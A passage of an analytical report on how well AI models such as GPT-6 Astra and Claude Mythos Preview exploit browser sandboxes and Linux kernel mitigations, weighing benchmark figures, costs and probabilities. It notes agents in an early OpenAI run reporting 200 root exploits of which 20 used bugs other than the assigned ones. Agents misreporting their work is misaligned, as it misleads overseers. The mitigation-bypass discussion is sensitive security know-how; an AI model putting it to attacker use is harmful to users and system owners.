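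The fall from 100 to 39 percent may not be strong evidence of contamination, because the two scores may measure different things. Under the original score, a bug gets full marks if any of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of code execution, and 39 percent of 20 bugs is 7.8, not a whole number, so the newer score is probably an average over many runs. All three scores would be whole numbers of successes out of 200 runs (78 for Astra, and 11 and 23 for Sol), but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of runs.

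The difference could be large. If Astra had a 39 percent chance of success in each run on every bug, its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 0.92$$

Its score on the newer bugs would then be at least 92 percent under the original rules. At the other extreme, Astra might succeed nearly every time on eight bugs and never on the other 12. It would then reach code execution on only 40 percent of the bugs, however many attempts it had. Results for each bug would show which case is closer to the truth, but OpenAI gives only the overall score.

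The failures also don't show how often the sandbox stopped Astra, because OpenAI didn't run the newer bugs with the sandbox off and warns that some may not allow code execution at all under the test's conditions. The 39 percent is better evidence of what Astra can still exploit despite the sandbox, because the test used recent versions of both V8 and the sandbox, and Astra couldn't have read about the assigned bugs in training.

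Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in what OpenAI calls an exploit chain. OpenAI doesn't say what the zero-days did. If either one let Astra escape the heap sandbox, the sandbox had worked as its designers intended, because the attacker needed a second bug in addition to the assigned one. But Astra found that second bug itself, although the test asked it only to exploit the one it had been given.

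## Process sandboxes and complete browser attacks

An agent that escapes V8's heap sandbox and runs its own code has taken over one process. To reach the user's files or other programs, it still has to get out of the process sandbox.

### How a browser divides its privileges

A browser runs a web page's JavaScript and draws the page in a process called a renderer, which Firefox calls a content process. A separate process with more privileges, the browser process, handles files and other resources. When a user downloads a picture, the renderer can't write it to disk, so it sends a message to the browser process, which checks the request and saves the file.

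According to Chromium's design documents, a privileged process called the broker starts each sandboxed process, sets its rules, and carries out permitted actions on its behalf. On Windows, the renderer runs with a restricted token, a cut-down version of the user's login credentials. According to Chromium, the browser process therefore has to get almost everything the renderer uses and hand it over.

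The operating system's kernel enforces these limits. A program can't open a file or a network connection directly and must instead send the kernel a request, known as a system call. On Linux, Chromium restricts the renderer with namespaces and a system-call filter called seccomp-BPF. Namespaces give a process its own limited view of the system, which may leave out the user's files or the network. The filter checks each system call and rejects those the renderer doesn't need. Chromium uses Apple's Seatbelt sandbox on macOS, and on Windows it combines restricted tokens with several other system features.

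The decisive checks have to happen outside the renderer, because an attacker who controls the renderer can skip any check inside it. Chromium's sandboxed processes check some requests against the rules before sending them, but its developers use this only to save time and don't rely on it for security.

Site isolation also puts different websites in separate processes. Without it, the gallery and the bank could share a renderer, and an attacker who took over that renderer could read the bank's data from memory without escaping the sandbox.

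### Why one bug usually isn't enough

A single serious bug can't compromise Firefox in most cases, according to Mozilla's account of its work with AI models, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A JIT bug, for example, lets the attacker run code only in a sandboxed process that belongs to one site. The attacker then needs another flaw, which could be in the browser process, another privileged process, or the kernel. Vulnerability databases list these second-stage flaws separately. Rapid7 (2026) describes one in Chrome that could help an attacker escape the sandbox, but only an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process".

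Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of taking over the renderer and a 10 percent chance of then escaping from it. If the stages are independent, so that success at the first doesn't change the odds at the second, the chance of a complete attack is

$$p_1 \times p_2 = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

An agent that started from scratch after every failure would need 20 attempts on average to carry out a complete attack. It would have a 40 percent chance of succeeding within the first ten.

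However, an agent working on its own copy of the browser can keep a first stage that works and retry only the second. If it makes up to ten tries at each stage, its chance of completing both is

$$(1 - 0.5^{10}) \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 0.65$$

Retrying makes up for much of the difficulty that the second stage adds, unless the agent can't reach any exploitable flaw outside the renderer. In that case, $p_2$ is zero and more tries don't help.

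The reliability of the finished exploit matters against a real victim, where retries are riskier. It is the product of the reliabilities of the individual stages, so two stages that each work 90 percent of the time produce an attack that works 81 percent of the time.

A kernel flaw can break the assumption of independence. Even a tightly restricted renderer has to make some system calls. If the kernel code that handles one of them has an exploitable flaw, the attacker can go straight from the renderer to the kernel, which enforces the sandbox and controls administrator rights.

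Suppose full control of the machine requires a third stage after the sandbox escape, also with a 10 percent chance of success. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.5 percent. But a kernel flaw that the renderer can reach may let the agent complete both later stages at once. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, its chance of full control is 5 percent, ten times higher. The same flaw may also work from inside other browsers on that operating system, so the agent could reuse it with each new renderer bug. System-call filters reduce this risk by keeping the renderer away from much of the kernel's code, but they can't block the calls that the renderer needs.

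### The Firefox 147 test left the sandbox out

Anthropic's main browser test measures only the first stage of a browser attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits from bugs in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. It got as far as controlling the processor's registers in 29 more attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had found the bugs, produced only two exploits in several hundred attempts.

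According to the safety documentation that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, the model received 50 categories of crash, with examples, and had five trials starting from each category. It succeeded in 72 percent of these 250 trials. The target was the JavaScript engine's stand-alone shell, in a test program that imitated a Firefox content process but lacked the process sandbox and some of the browser's other defences.

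To succeed, an exploit had to read a secret and copy it to another directory. A process sandbox is designed to stop a compromised process from getting this kind of file access. With the sandbox on, many of the same exploits might still have taken over the process but failed to copy the file.

Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, even when the trial started from a different category of crash, because the task included looking through the crashes and choosing the most useful one. Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The 72 percent therefore measures how consistently Mythos Preview could pick out a good bug and exploit it, not the share of bugs it could exploit.

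Anthropic also ran the test without the crashes from those two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, so its success didn't depend entirely on the easiest targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs than with them. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising, failed to build primitives from them, and neglected others that it could exploit.

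In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on the test. Unless the setup has changed, a higher score shows progress only on the first stage.

### Searching for the second bug

Mozilla's engineers have tested AI agents on part of the second stage. They asked the agents to find sandbox escapes and let them assume that an attacker already controlled the content process. This assumption sets $p_1$ to 100 percent in the earlier arithmetic. The agents could change Firefox's source code as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandboxed process, because a real attacker who controlled that process could run any code in it.

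Even Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown vulnerabilities this way. Mozilla published 12 reports from its wider search for bugs, and several describe ways for a compromised content process to attack the privileged one. In one, the privileged process misinterprets a value from the content process. In others, carefully timed messages make the privileged process use memory it has already released. Conventional testing with generated inputs rarely finds bugs like these.

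Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. These counts don't measure how many sandbox escapes an attacker could have built, because the bugs come from all over the browser and Mozilla rates severity from symptoms, such as a use-after-free, usually without building an exploit to check whether one is possible.

Mozilla also reports success with a defence against sandbox escapes. In recent years, security researchers had escaped Firefox's process sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in the privileged process. Prototypes are the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla's engineers froze them by default instead of fixing each case separately, and this made such tampering impossible in general. When the engineers read the agents' logs, they found many attempts to use this route,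 and the change had stopped all of them.

Mozilla doesn't give the number of attempts, and the attack abuses the rules of JavaScript rather than corrupting memory. The case is still useful evidence about agents, because they repeatedly tried a method that had worked for people and a hard barrier stopped them. If Mozilla had only fixed the known cases, the agents could have searched for one it had missed.

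### Mythos Preview's four-vulnerability chain

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude could not yet produce "full-chain" exploits, which combine several vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox. A month later, Carlini and colleagues described one that Mythos Preview produced, which combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. They say the zero-day exploits they describe worked against systems with all defences on.

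It is unclear how much of the chain the model built alone. Carlini and colleagues credit the whole exploit to Mythos Preview in their introduction. In their more detailed account, they say the model found read and write primitives in several browsers without help and combined them into exploits, and that Anthropic's researchers then "worked with" the model to make the exploits more serious.

One result of that joint work let a malicious website read data belonging to another site, such as the victim's bank. Such an attack can do serious harm without giving the attacker access to the user's files. In another case, the researchers added a sandbox escape and an exploit that raised the attacker's privileges. The resulting web page would have let the attacker write to the kernel of any visitor's operating system.

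The second case may be the four-vulnerability chain, although Carlini and colleagues don't say so. If it is, people were involved in the stage that the process sandbox adds to an attack. They may only have told the model what to aim for, which would be consistent with an agent that can complete a browser attack by itself, or they may have supplied ideas it lacked, which would not be.

According to Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes through known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes in an outside test, but it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with current patches. The test used the sandbox the model itself was working in, which was probably not a browser's. Anthropic also says the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit might have changed the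 result.

### GPT-6 Astra's browser attack

OpenAI gives a clearer account of an agent completing both stages. Its security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the browser's source code, several builds, debuggers and other common tools, and web access. It ran in Codex at the "Ultra" reasoning setting and could use up to 64 additional agents, called subagents, to work on parts of the task in parallel.

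After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the production version's security mitigations. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it did so in another 12 hours. The finished chain could run commands on the host computer, according to OpenAI.

Those 12 hours include the ordinary work of moving an exploit to a different build, as well as any time spent getting past the mitigations missing from the first build. OpenAI doesn't say which mitigations were missing or whether Astra needed additional vulnerabilities to get past them. The process sandbox may have been fully active in the first build, so the extra time doesn't show how much the sandbox slowed Astra.

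The total of 41 hours also understates the amount of work, since OpenAI says Astra could use up to 64 subagents. If all 64 had run throughout, they would have worked a combined 2,624 hours, or about 109 days. The real figure is probably lower, because 64 was the maximum. OpenAI doesn't give the cost. It also doesn't say how many other attempts, if any, failed, so Astra's success rate is unknown.

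Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* gives a rough idea of the usual scale of this work. It describes a chain of five vulnerabilities that leads from Chrome's JavaScript engine to the separate process that handles graphics. The Calif team developed the chain over three months of part-time work, using Gemini, Claude and other AI tools. This isn't directly comparable with Astra's 41 hours, because OpenAI hasn't named the browser involved and the Calif team reports calendar time, not hours worked.

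### Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber

OpenAI also tested Astra on Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets made up of runtimes (which run other programs' code), parsers (which read files in particular formats) and egress proxies (which control outgoing network traffic). The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses internally as a first layer of defence, with containers, operating systems and virtual machines behind it. The benchmark doesn't test a browser's process sandbox. The agent gets the source code and has to capture a secret flag. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days.

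| Type of target | Number | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| File parsers | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Egress proxies | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 10 | 1 |

The difference between the models is large even for such a small test. The 95 percent ranges are 27 to 65 percent for Astra and 1 to 22 percent for Sol. But capturing a flag means breaking the first layer, like taking over a renderer in a browser. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this layer holding, and Sandbox Bench doesn't measure whether Astra could have broken through the layers behind it.

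Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran a larger evaluation in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of real systems, including phones, databases and hosted services, with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and gives the model no hints about where to look. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

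| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The difficulty labels are only predictions, and they don't match the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges do seem harder. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if it had the same 39 percent chance on each as on the Hard ones. With so few challenges, though, its true success rate on Elite ones could be as high as 35 percent.

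In one successful challenge, Astra found a zero-day in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code in the affected process. Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox for the challenge, and says that an attacker would also need a sandbox escape under ordinary settings. Like the Firefox 147 test, this result is evidence about the first stage of a browser attack, although here Astra had to find the bug as well as exploit it.

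### Do the two Astra results conflict?

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports a successful attack that ran code outside the sandbox in the official stable release of a browser. Both can be true, since Irregular may not have given Astra the same kind of task or resources as OpenAI did.

In OpenAI's test, Astra had web access and could use 64 subagents for more than a day. OpenAI notes that Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. Irregular doesn't publish its time or subagent limits, but testing 226 challenges at the scale of OpenAI's browser test would have been expensive. More time and parallel work matter especially when an attack requires a chain of vulnerabilities, because the agent can keep the first one it finds while it searches for the second.

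Irregular and OpenAI may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular doesn't define a fully hardened target or say whether any of the seven Elite challenges required a complete browser attack. Its only published browser case couldn't have produced a complete attack because the sandbox was off. The single browser OpenAI chose for its test may have been easier to attack than Irregular's hardest targets.

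The most likely explanation is that Astra can complete attacks on some hardened targets when it has a large budget, but can't yet do so routinely. If so, a process sandbox still adds a lot of work for an attacker, but it no longer guarantees that finishing the attack requires a human expert.

### What outsiders can check

The strongest claims about complete browser attacks come from the companies that developed the models, and outsiders can't reproduce the results from what the companies have published. OpenAI withholds the browser's name and configuration and the details of the exploit. It says it reported the vulnerabilities to the software's developers, who could confirm that the bugs are real, but confirming that Astra worked without expert help would require the records of the run.

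Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash for each of two browser exploits. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. They promised to release the documents behind the hashes within 135 days of reporting the vulnerabilities. Until then, readers can't tell from a hash whether the exploit works, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could even be empty. After the release, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same file in April 2026. Even if the exploit works, they still couldn't tell from the file how much of it the model wrote.

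Withholding the details is reasonable while users remain exposed, and Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for several months after a fix. It published 12 reports early, so outsiders can examine those bugs and their fixes. But they can't use the reports to check a complete attack, because the sandbox escapes among them start from a content process that the attacker already controls.

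## Mitigations in the Linux kernel

The kernel enforces process sandboxes, file permissions and separation between users, so an attacker who can corrupt its memory can usually disable all three. Most kernel exploits are local privilege escalations. In these attacks, someone who already runs code on the machine as an ordinary user, perhaps through a stolen login or a hijacked browser process, becomes root, the account with full administrator rights.

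An attacker who can run code on the machine has a big advantage. They can send the kernel millions of requests, time its responses, and use a leaked address immediately. Some mitigations that work well against attacks delivered through an image file or a network packet are weaker against an attacker with this access.

### Why KASLR is weaker than ASLR

KASLR moves the kernel's code to a random position when the machine starts. On ordinary x86-64 machines, the code has to fit in a range of one gigabyte and start on a two-megabyte boundary, which leaves at most

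$$\frac{2^{30}}{2^{21}} = 2^9 = 512$$

positions, compared with about 268 million for a shared library.

Guessing is still a poor strategy on a real machine, because a wrong guess can crash the system, which then restarts with a new position. But in ExploitGym, agents can reset the target as often as they like. If a reset took ten seconds, an agent with an otherwise reliable exploit would have about a 75 percent chance of guessing the position within two hours.

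The kernel also keeps its position in memory until the next restart, which may be months away on a server. Every program on the machine shares the same kernel, so a kernel address leaked through one program helps an attack from any other. ASLR, by contrast, normally gives each program its own addresses every time it starts.

Local attackers may not need a bug to find the kernel's position. A program isn't allowed to read kernel memory, but the time the processor takes to handle a forbidden address can depend on whether anything is stored there. Wang and colleagues list such side-channel leaks among the ways agents got past KASLR in ExploitGym. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found another kind of leak, in which the kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs one of its own addresses. This was a design mistake and involved no memory corruption.

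Linux randomises the location of the kernel's heap separately from that of its code, so finding the code doesn't reveal where the heap is. In one of Mythos Preview's exploits, the model found the code easily once it could read kernel memory, but finding its own data in the heap was harder.

### Keeping the kernel out of user memory

For years, a common way to finish a kernel attack was to put instructions in a user program's memory and make the kernel jump to them. Supervisor Mode Execution Prevention (SMEP), a processor feature, stops the kernel from running anything in that memory. Supervisor Mode Access Prevention (SMAP) stops the kernel from reading or writing it, so an attacker can't build a fake kernel object there and point the kernel to it. The kernel briefly lifts SMAP each time it needs to copy data to or from a program.

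SMEP and SMAP block an exploit from making the kernel run code or use data in the attacker's own memory. They don't rely on secrets, so knowing every kernel address doesn't defeat them. But programs constantly give the kernel data to store, such as messages and network packets, and an attacker can put chosen bytes into kernel memory the same way. The attacker then has to find out where those bytes are and reuse existing kernel code instead of supplying new instructions.

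Another check, hardened usercopy, limits what the kernel copies out to programs. It blocks copies from most kinds of kernel object, including the ones that record users' privileges. Mythos Preview ran into this check while exploiting a bug that let it read kernel memory one byte at a time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model finished the exploit by reading only from areas that the check allows. The check made the exploit longer and more complicated.

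### Separating objects in the kernel heap

The kernel divides its heap into caches, each with slots of a fixed size. Unrelated parts of the kernel often share a cache because their objects are about the same size. This helps an attacker exploit a use-after-free bug by filling the freed slot with a different kind of object.

One defence gives a sensitive type of object its own cache, so nothing else can use its slots. Another makes several copies of each shared cache. The kernel picks a copy for each memory request based on where in the code the request came from and a random value chosen at startup. Linux uses 16 copies, so two places in the code have a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a copy.

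An attacker can improve those odds with several kinds of replacement object. If $k$ kinds come from different places in the code, the chance that at least one of them shares a cache with the released object is

$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^k$$

This is 6 percent for one kind and 48 percent for ten. It takes 19 kinds, all useful to the attacker, to get above 70 percent.

Attackers can get around both defences with a cross-cache attack. Caches get their memory from the kernel in whole pages. If an attacker can empty every slot in a page, the kernel may take the page back and use it for something else, so it no longer matters which cache the released object was in. The attacker needs control over many neighbouring objects, and other activity on the machine can make the attack fail. Mythos Preview used a cross-cache attack in one of the exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe.

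### Control-flow integrity in the kernel

Linux can also check that each indirect call in the kernel goes to a function of the expected type, much as Clang's CFI does in ordinary programs. Android phones use this check, but most desktop and server distributions have built their kernels without it.

Type-based control-flow integrity (CFI) might have stopped one of Mythos Preview's exploits. The exploit corrupted a pointer so that the kernel's network code called a function that changes a process's privileges. That function's type differs from the one the call expected, so a kernel with type-based CFI should have rejected the call. When Carlini and colleagues say that all defences were on, they therefore probably mean the ones that a typical distribution turns on.

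As in ordinary programs, CFI doesn't help against attacks that change only data. Wang and colleagues report that some agents in ExploitGym overwrote strings that the kernel keeps in writable memory and uses as settings.

### Limits on user namespaces

Many parts of the kernel normally accept requests only from administrators. An ordinary user can't change the machine's firewall rules, for example, and so can't exploit a bug in the code that processes them. User namespaces expose such bugs by letting an ordinary user's process act as the administrator of a private network, whose firewall rules the kernel processes with the same code. Containers and some browser sandboxes depend on user namespaces, so distributions can't simply remove them.

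An administrator can stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Their requests to the firewall code then fail before they reach any bug in it. This reduces the number of bugs an attacker can reach, but a bug in code that every program can use is as easy to exploit as before.

Suppose the kernel has 100 exploitable bugs, 60 of which require a user namespace, and an agent has a 2 percent chance of finding and exploiting each one. Its chance of becoming root through at least one of them is

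$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

with namespaces allowed and

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

with them blocked. If a better agent had a 10 percent chance on each bug, it would succeed about 99 percent of the time even with namespaces blocked. Limiting the number of reachable bugs works much better when few are left.

The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026) describes an exploit that this limit would have blocked. Lee Jia Jie, a researcher at the security company STAR Labs, used AI to help find a use-after-free in the kernel's network code and to speed up the exploit. The exploit worked in all ten of his test runs on CentOS Stream 9, taking between nine and 111 seconds, but only because that system let ordinary users create namespaces. Lee hasn't published the model, the prompts or a record of the work, so nobody can separate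 the AI's contribution from his. He said AI still had many blind spots and that human judgement was necessary throughout.

Blocking user namespaces doesn't help if a program already has administrator rights over the real network. XBOW, a company that sells an automated hacking system, says its AI found a kernel bug that turns those rights into root and did most of the exploitation work. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* notes that many privileged containers have such rights. Containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so malicious software in one could use a bug like this to take over the host and every other container.

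### What Google pays people to bypass

Google's kernelCTF reward program provides the best public record of how people exploit the Linux kernel. Participants attack a machine that Google runs, capture a flag, report the bug, and later publish their exploit with an explanation. In June 2023, kernelCTF replaced an older program, kCTF, for kernel bugs, according to Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*.

Google's rules divide the reward for its main target into four parts:

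| Part | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | $21,337 | First exploit for that version of the kernel |
| Stability | $10,000 | Works in at least 90 percent of runs, without Google supplying the kernel's position |
| Reduced attack surface | $20,000 | Works without unprivileged user namespaces |
| Zero-day | $20,000 | No patch or public report of the bug when the participant submitted it |

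These amounts come from a version of the rules written when the target ran Linux 6.1. They still seem to apply, because they add up to $71,337, the minimum reward that IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Bug bedroht Chrome und Android* reports for an exploit in July 2026.

Under the rules, KASLR is a fairly minor obstacle. An exploit that can't find the kernel's position can still earn the base reward, because Google will supply the position, and the participant loses only the $10,000 stability bonus. Avoiding user namespaces is worth $20,000. On a different target, similar to the kernels in Google's cloud service, an exploit earns $21,000, or half as much if it uses namespaces or io_uring, a feature for fast input and output. Google chose these amounts, so they are better evidence of what it wants to encourage than of how much work an exploit took.

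The early submissions also suggest that KASLR did little to slow experts once somebody had found a good technique for leaking addresses. Google (2022) reported that researchers had used the kernel's message queues to leak information in every submission so far. Such a technique can work with many different bugs, so a new exploit doesn't necessarily need a new way to leak addresses. Google offered an extra $20,000 for similarly powerful new techniques.

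Google has put more effort into hardening the heap. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded in 2022 that heap-corruption bugs in the kernel could be made much harder to exploit. It built a kernel with experimental defences against cross-cache attacks, writes past the end of heap objects, corruption of the lists of free slots, and misuse of objects whose size an attacker can choose. Google offered an extra $21,000 to anyone who beat these defences, and SC Media reported a new maximum reward of $133,337 per exploit.

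kernelCTF still has a hardened target under the rules quoted above. It runs an older kernel that Google updates less often, so participants have a larger choice of known bugs and can concentrate on bypassing the defences. An exploit doesn't count if it uses a type of bug that the defences don't cover. It must also work at least 70 percent of the time, because this kernel uses the randomised caches described earlier. An exploit with a single kind of replacement object would succeed about 6 percent of the time by luck, so the threshold excludes participants who simply keep trying.

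Kernel settings can remove bugs. The paid target is configured not to interrupt kernel code partway through to run something else. *Linux Kernel*, a glossary from the training company Zero Day Engineering, explains that this closes some race conditions, which are bugs where two operations interfere with each other if they happen at the wrong moment.

The July exploit is an expert's attack on a race condition that is still open. Jaeyoung Chung found the race in epoll, which programs use to wait for input from several places at once. The operations have to collide within about six processor instructions, yet the exploit reportedly works about 99 percent of the time. Chung used a cross-cache attack and finished with a return-oriented programming chain. Administrators can't turn epoll off, and a compromised Chrome renderer can reach it from inside its process sandbox.

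IT-Administrator reports that only about ten of the roughly 130 vulnerabilities exploited through kernelCTF could be used to gain root on Android. Most of the exploits would be useless against a phone, even though they worked against Google's test machines. Restricting what an attacker can reach seems to rule out far more attacks than hiding the kernel's location in memory does. However, kernelCTF results don't allow a precise ranking of the mitigations, because participants don't report how many hours they spent on each one.

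### ExploitGym's kernel results

Some of ExploitGym's 193 kernel bugs come from kernelCTF and have known exploits, and the rest come from syzbot, Google's automated kernel tester. Each agent starts as a restricted user in a virtual machine and has to read a flag that even the administrator of a user namespace can't open.

The benchmark's kernel switches cover only KASLR and user namespaces, not SMEP, SMAP or heap hardening. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for the four models that solved at least one kernel task.

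| Model | Solved, mitigations off | Solved again, mitigations on | Survival rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 | 36% | 20–57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0–79% |

The samples are very small. One more success would have raised Mythos Preview's survival rate by eight percentage points, and GPT-5.4's survival rate of 100 percent comes from a single bug. The results don't show that GPT-5.5 is better than Mythos Preview at getting past kernel mitigations, although GPT-5.5 solved more kernel tasks with the mitigations off.

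Together, the models repeated 12 of 36 successes (33 percent) in the kernel, compared with 23 percent in V8 and 15 percent in userspace. The kernel was the hardest target to exploit, but an exploit that worked there was the most likely to survive the mitigations.

The mitigations may explain some of this. KASLR chooses from few possible positions for the kernel, whose address leaks easily, and blocking namespaces has no effect on bugs that can be exploited without them. The choice of bugs probably matters too. People had already exploited the kernelCTF bugs on Google's live machines, usually with most defences on. Many of the userspace bugs came from automated testing and may never have been exploitable under ASLR. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 36 successes involved kernelCTF bugs.

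Published exploits may also have helped. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to public walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit some old kernel bugs. ExploitGym's judge is supposed to reject copies of public exploits, but a model could still benefit from having read about one.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernel exploitation is hard for agents:

- **A shared heap.** Every process uses the same kernel heap, so other programs keep changing the layout that the agent is trying to arrange.
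- **Race conditions.** Many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control.
- **Differences between builds.** A new version or a changed setting can alter the kernel's behaviour enough to require a different exploit.
- **Little feedback.** Debugging a kernel takes special tools, and a crash usually leaves little information about what went wrong.

These are not mitigations, and they all apply with KASLR off. They help explain why even the best model solved only 11 percent of the kernel tasks with the mitigations off. A busy server might be harder still to exploit, because it should have more activity to disturb the heap than ExploitGym's virtual machines, which each serve a single connection.

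### Mythos Preview on Linux and FreeBSD

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on more kernel bugs than it solved in ExploitGym. They gave it a list of 100 memory-corruption vulnerabilities reported in Linux in 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a root exploit for each, combining it with other bugs if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

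They published the costs of two successes. One, which started from a bug that let the model change single bits in neighbouring memory, took half a day and cost less than $1,000. The other started from the one-byte read and used an additional bug to gain control. It took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The cheaper exploit changed a memory permission without needing to learn a kernel address or redirect the kernel's execution, so KASLR, SMEP, SMAP and CFI had nothing to block. The more expensive exploit had to defeat KASLR and work around hardened usercopy. The extra $1,000 and half a day it took are not a reliable measure of those mitigations' effect, because the bugs were different, the published figures are upper limits, and Carlini and colleagues chose these two cases because they best showed the model's abilities. They don't give the total cost of the 40 attempts.

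Both exploits also required network administration rights, which Carlini and colleagues say most hardened machines don't give ordinary users. They add that the model had written similarly complex zero-day exploits that needed no special permissions. It had also produced nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two to four vulnerabilities.

Mythos Preview found many memory bugs in the Linux kernel that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layered defences.

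The same model did compromise FreeBSD, another operating system, over the internet. After several hours of scanning, it found a 17-year-old stack overflow in the kernel's file-sharing server and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker without a login full root access. FreeBSD doesn't randomise the position of its kernel, so the attacker didn't need a leaked code address. The attacker didn't need a canary value either, because FreeBSD used the compiler's basic canary option, which left the faulty function unprotected because its buffer held integers instead of characters.

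The comparison is consistent with KASLR being much stronger against remote attackers than against local ones. Remote attackers can't run a timing test on the target or try hundreds of local requests, and a failed attempt may crash the machine and alert its owner. However, the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the FreeBSD overflow may have been easier to exploit than any of the remote bugs in Linux.

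### OpenAI's 948 root exploits

The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's security program had produced 24 local privilege-escalation exploits for Linux and eight demonstrations of kernel address leaks. Five months later, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that found 948 vulnerabilities an ordinary user could exploit to become root.

The run used an unreleased model and took place in mid-October, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users could reach, about 7 percent of the kernel. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours, and others reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Agents then wrote 1,169 working root exploits, some of them for the same bug. The run cost $1,213,430, or about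 $1,280 for each distinct vulnerability.

The target machines ran the latest Linux kernel on a common desktop distribution with its standard protections on. Those protections didn't prevent root exploits on a large scale. Help Net Security doesn't report whether ordinary users could create user namespaces, which might account for many of the bugs. No run had the protections off for comparison, so the results don't show what share of exploits the protections blocked.

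OpenAI also ran its system against an adapted version of kernelCTF that used a hardened kernel and exposed less code to the attacker. The system produced 21 root exploits and 25 demonstrations of information leaks in 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936.

| Target | Root exploits | Cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard desktop system | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| Adapted kernelCTF | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

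Each exploit cost only about 23 percent more on the hardened kernel, but that figure doesn't show whether the hardening also left fewer bugs within the agents' reach. If the agents stopped because they had run out of reachable bugs, the hardening had blocked most of the ways in, which kept the total cost low. If they stopped because OpenAI had planned a smaller test, the same money would have produced about 26 exploits on the standard system, not many more than the 21 on the hardened one. Running both tests until the agents found nothing new would show which explanation is right.

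OpenAI estimates that the 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them all. That is 21 times $71,337, so the estimate appears to assume that every exploit would qualify for every bonus. Under the rules quoted earlier, only the first exploit for each version of the main target earns a reward, and a new version comes out every two to four weeks. Collecting all 21 rewards would therefore take between 10 and 19 months if nobody else submitted an exploit first.

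The October run also produced evidence that agents can go beyond known methods. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor outside kernel experts had seen before. The agents Heelan tested in January had instead combined known gaps. OpenAI is keeping the details private, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the ten would defeat a mitigation in general or only help with a particular kind of bug.

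In an early OpenAI run, agents claimed 200 root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits used a different zero-day from the one assigned. The agents had still gained root, but the count of exploitable bugs was wrong. OpenAI then added an independent check before the final figures.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads partly like marketing for the unreleased model, but outsiders can check some of the bugs. By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, the official kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 bugs, another 43 had patches waiting, and developers were discussing 299 in public. Outsiders can use those fixes to confirm that the bugs were real, but not that each exploit worked with the protections on.

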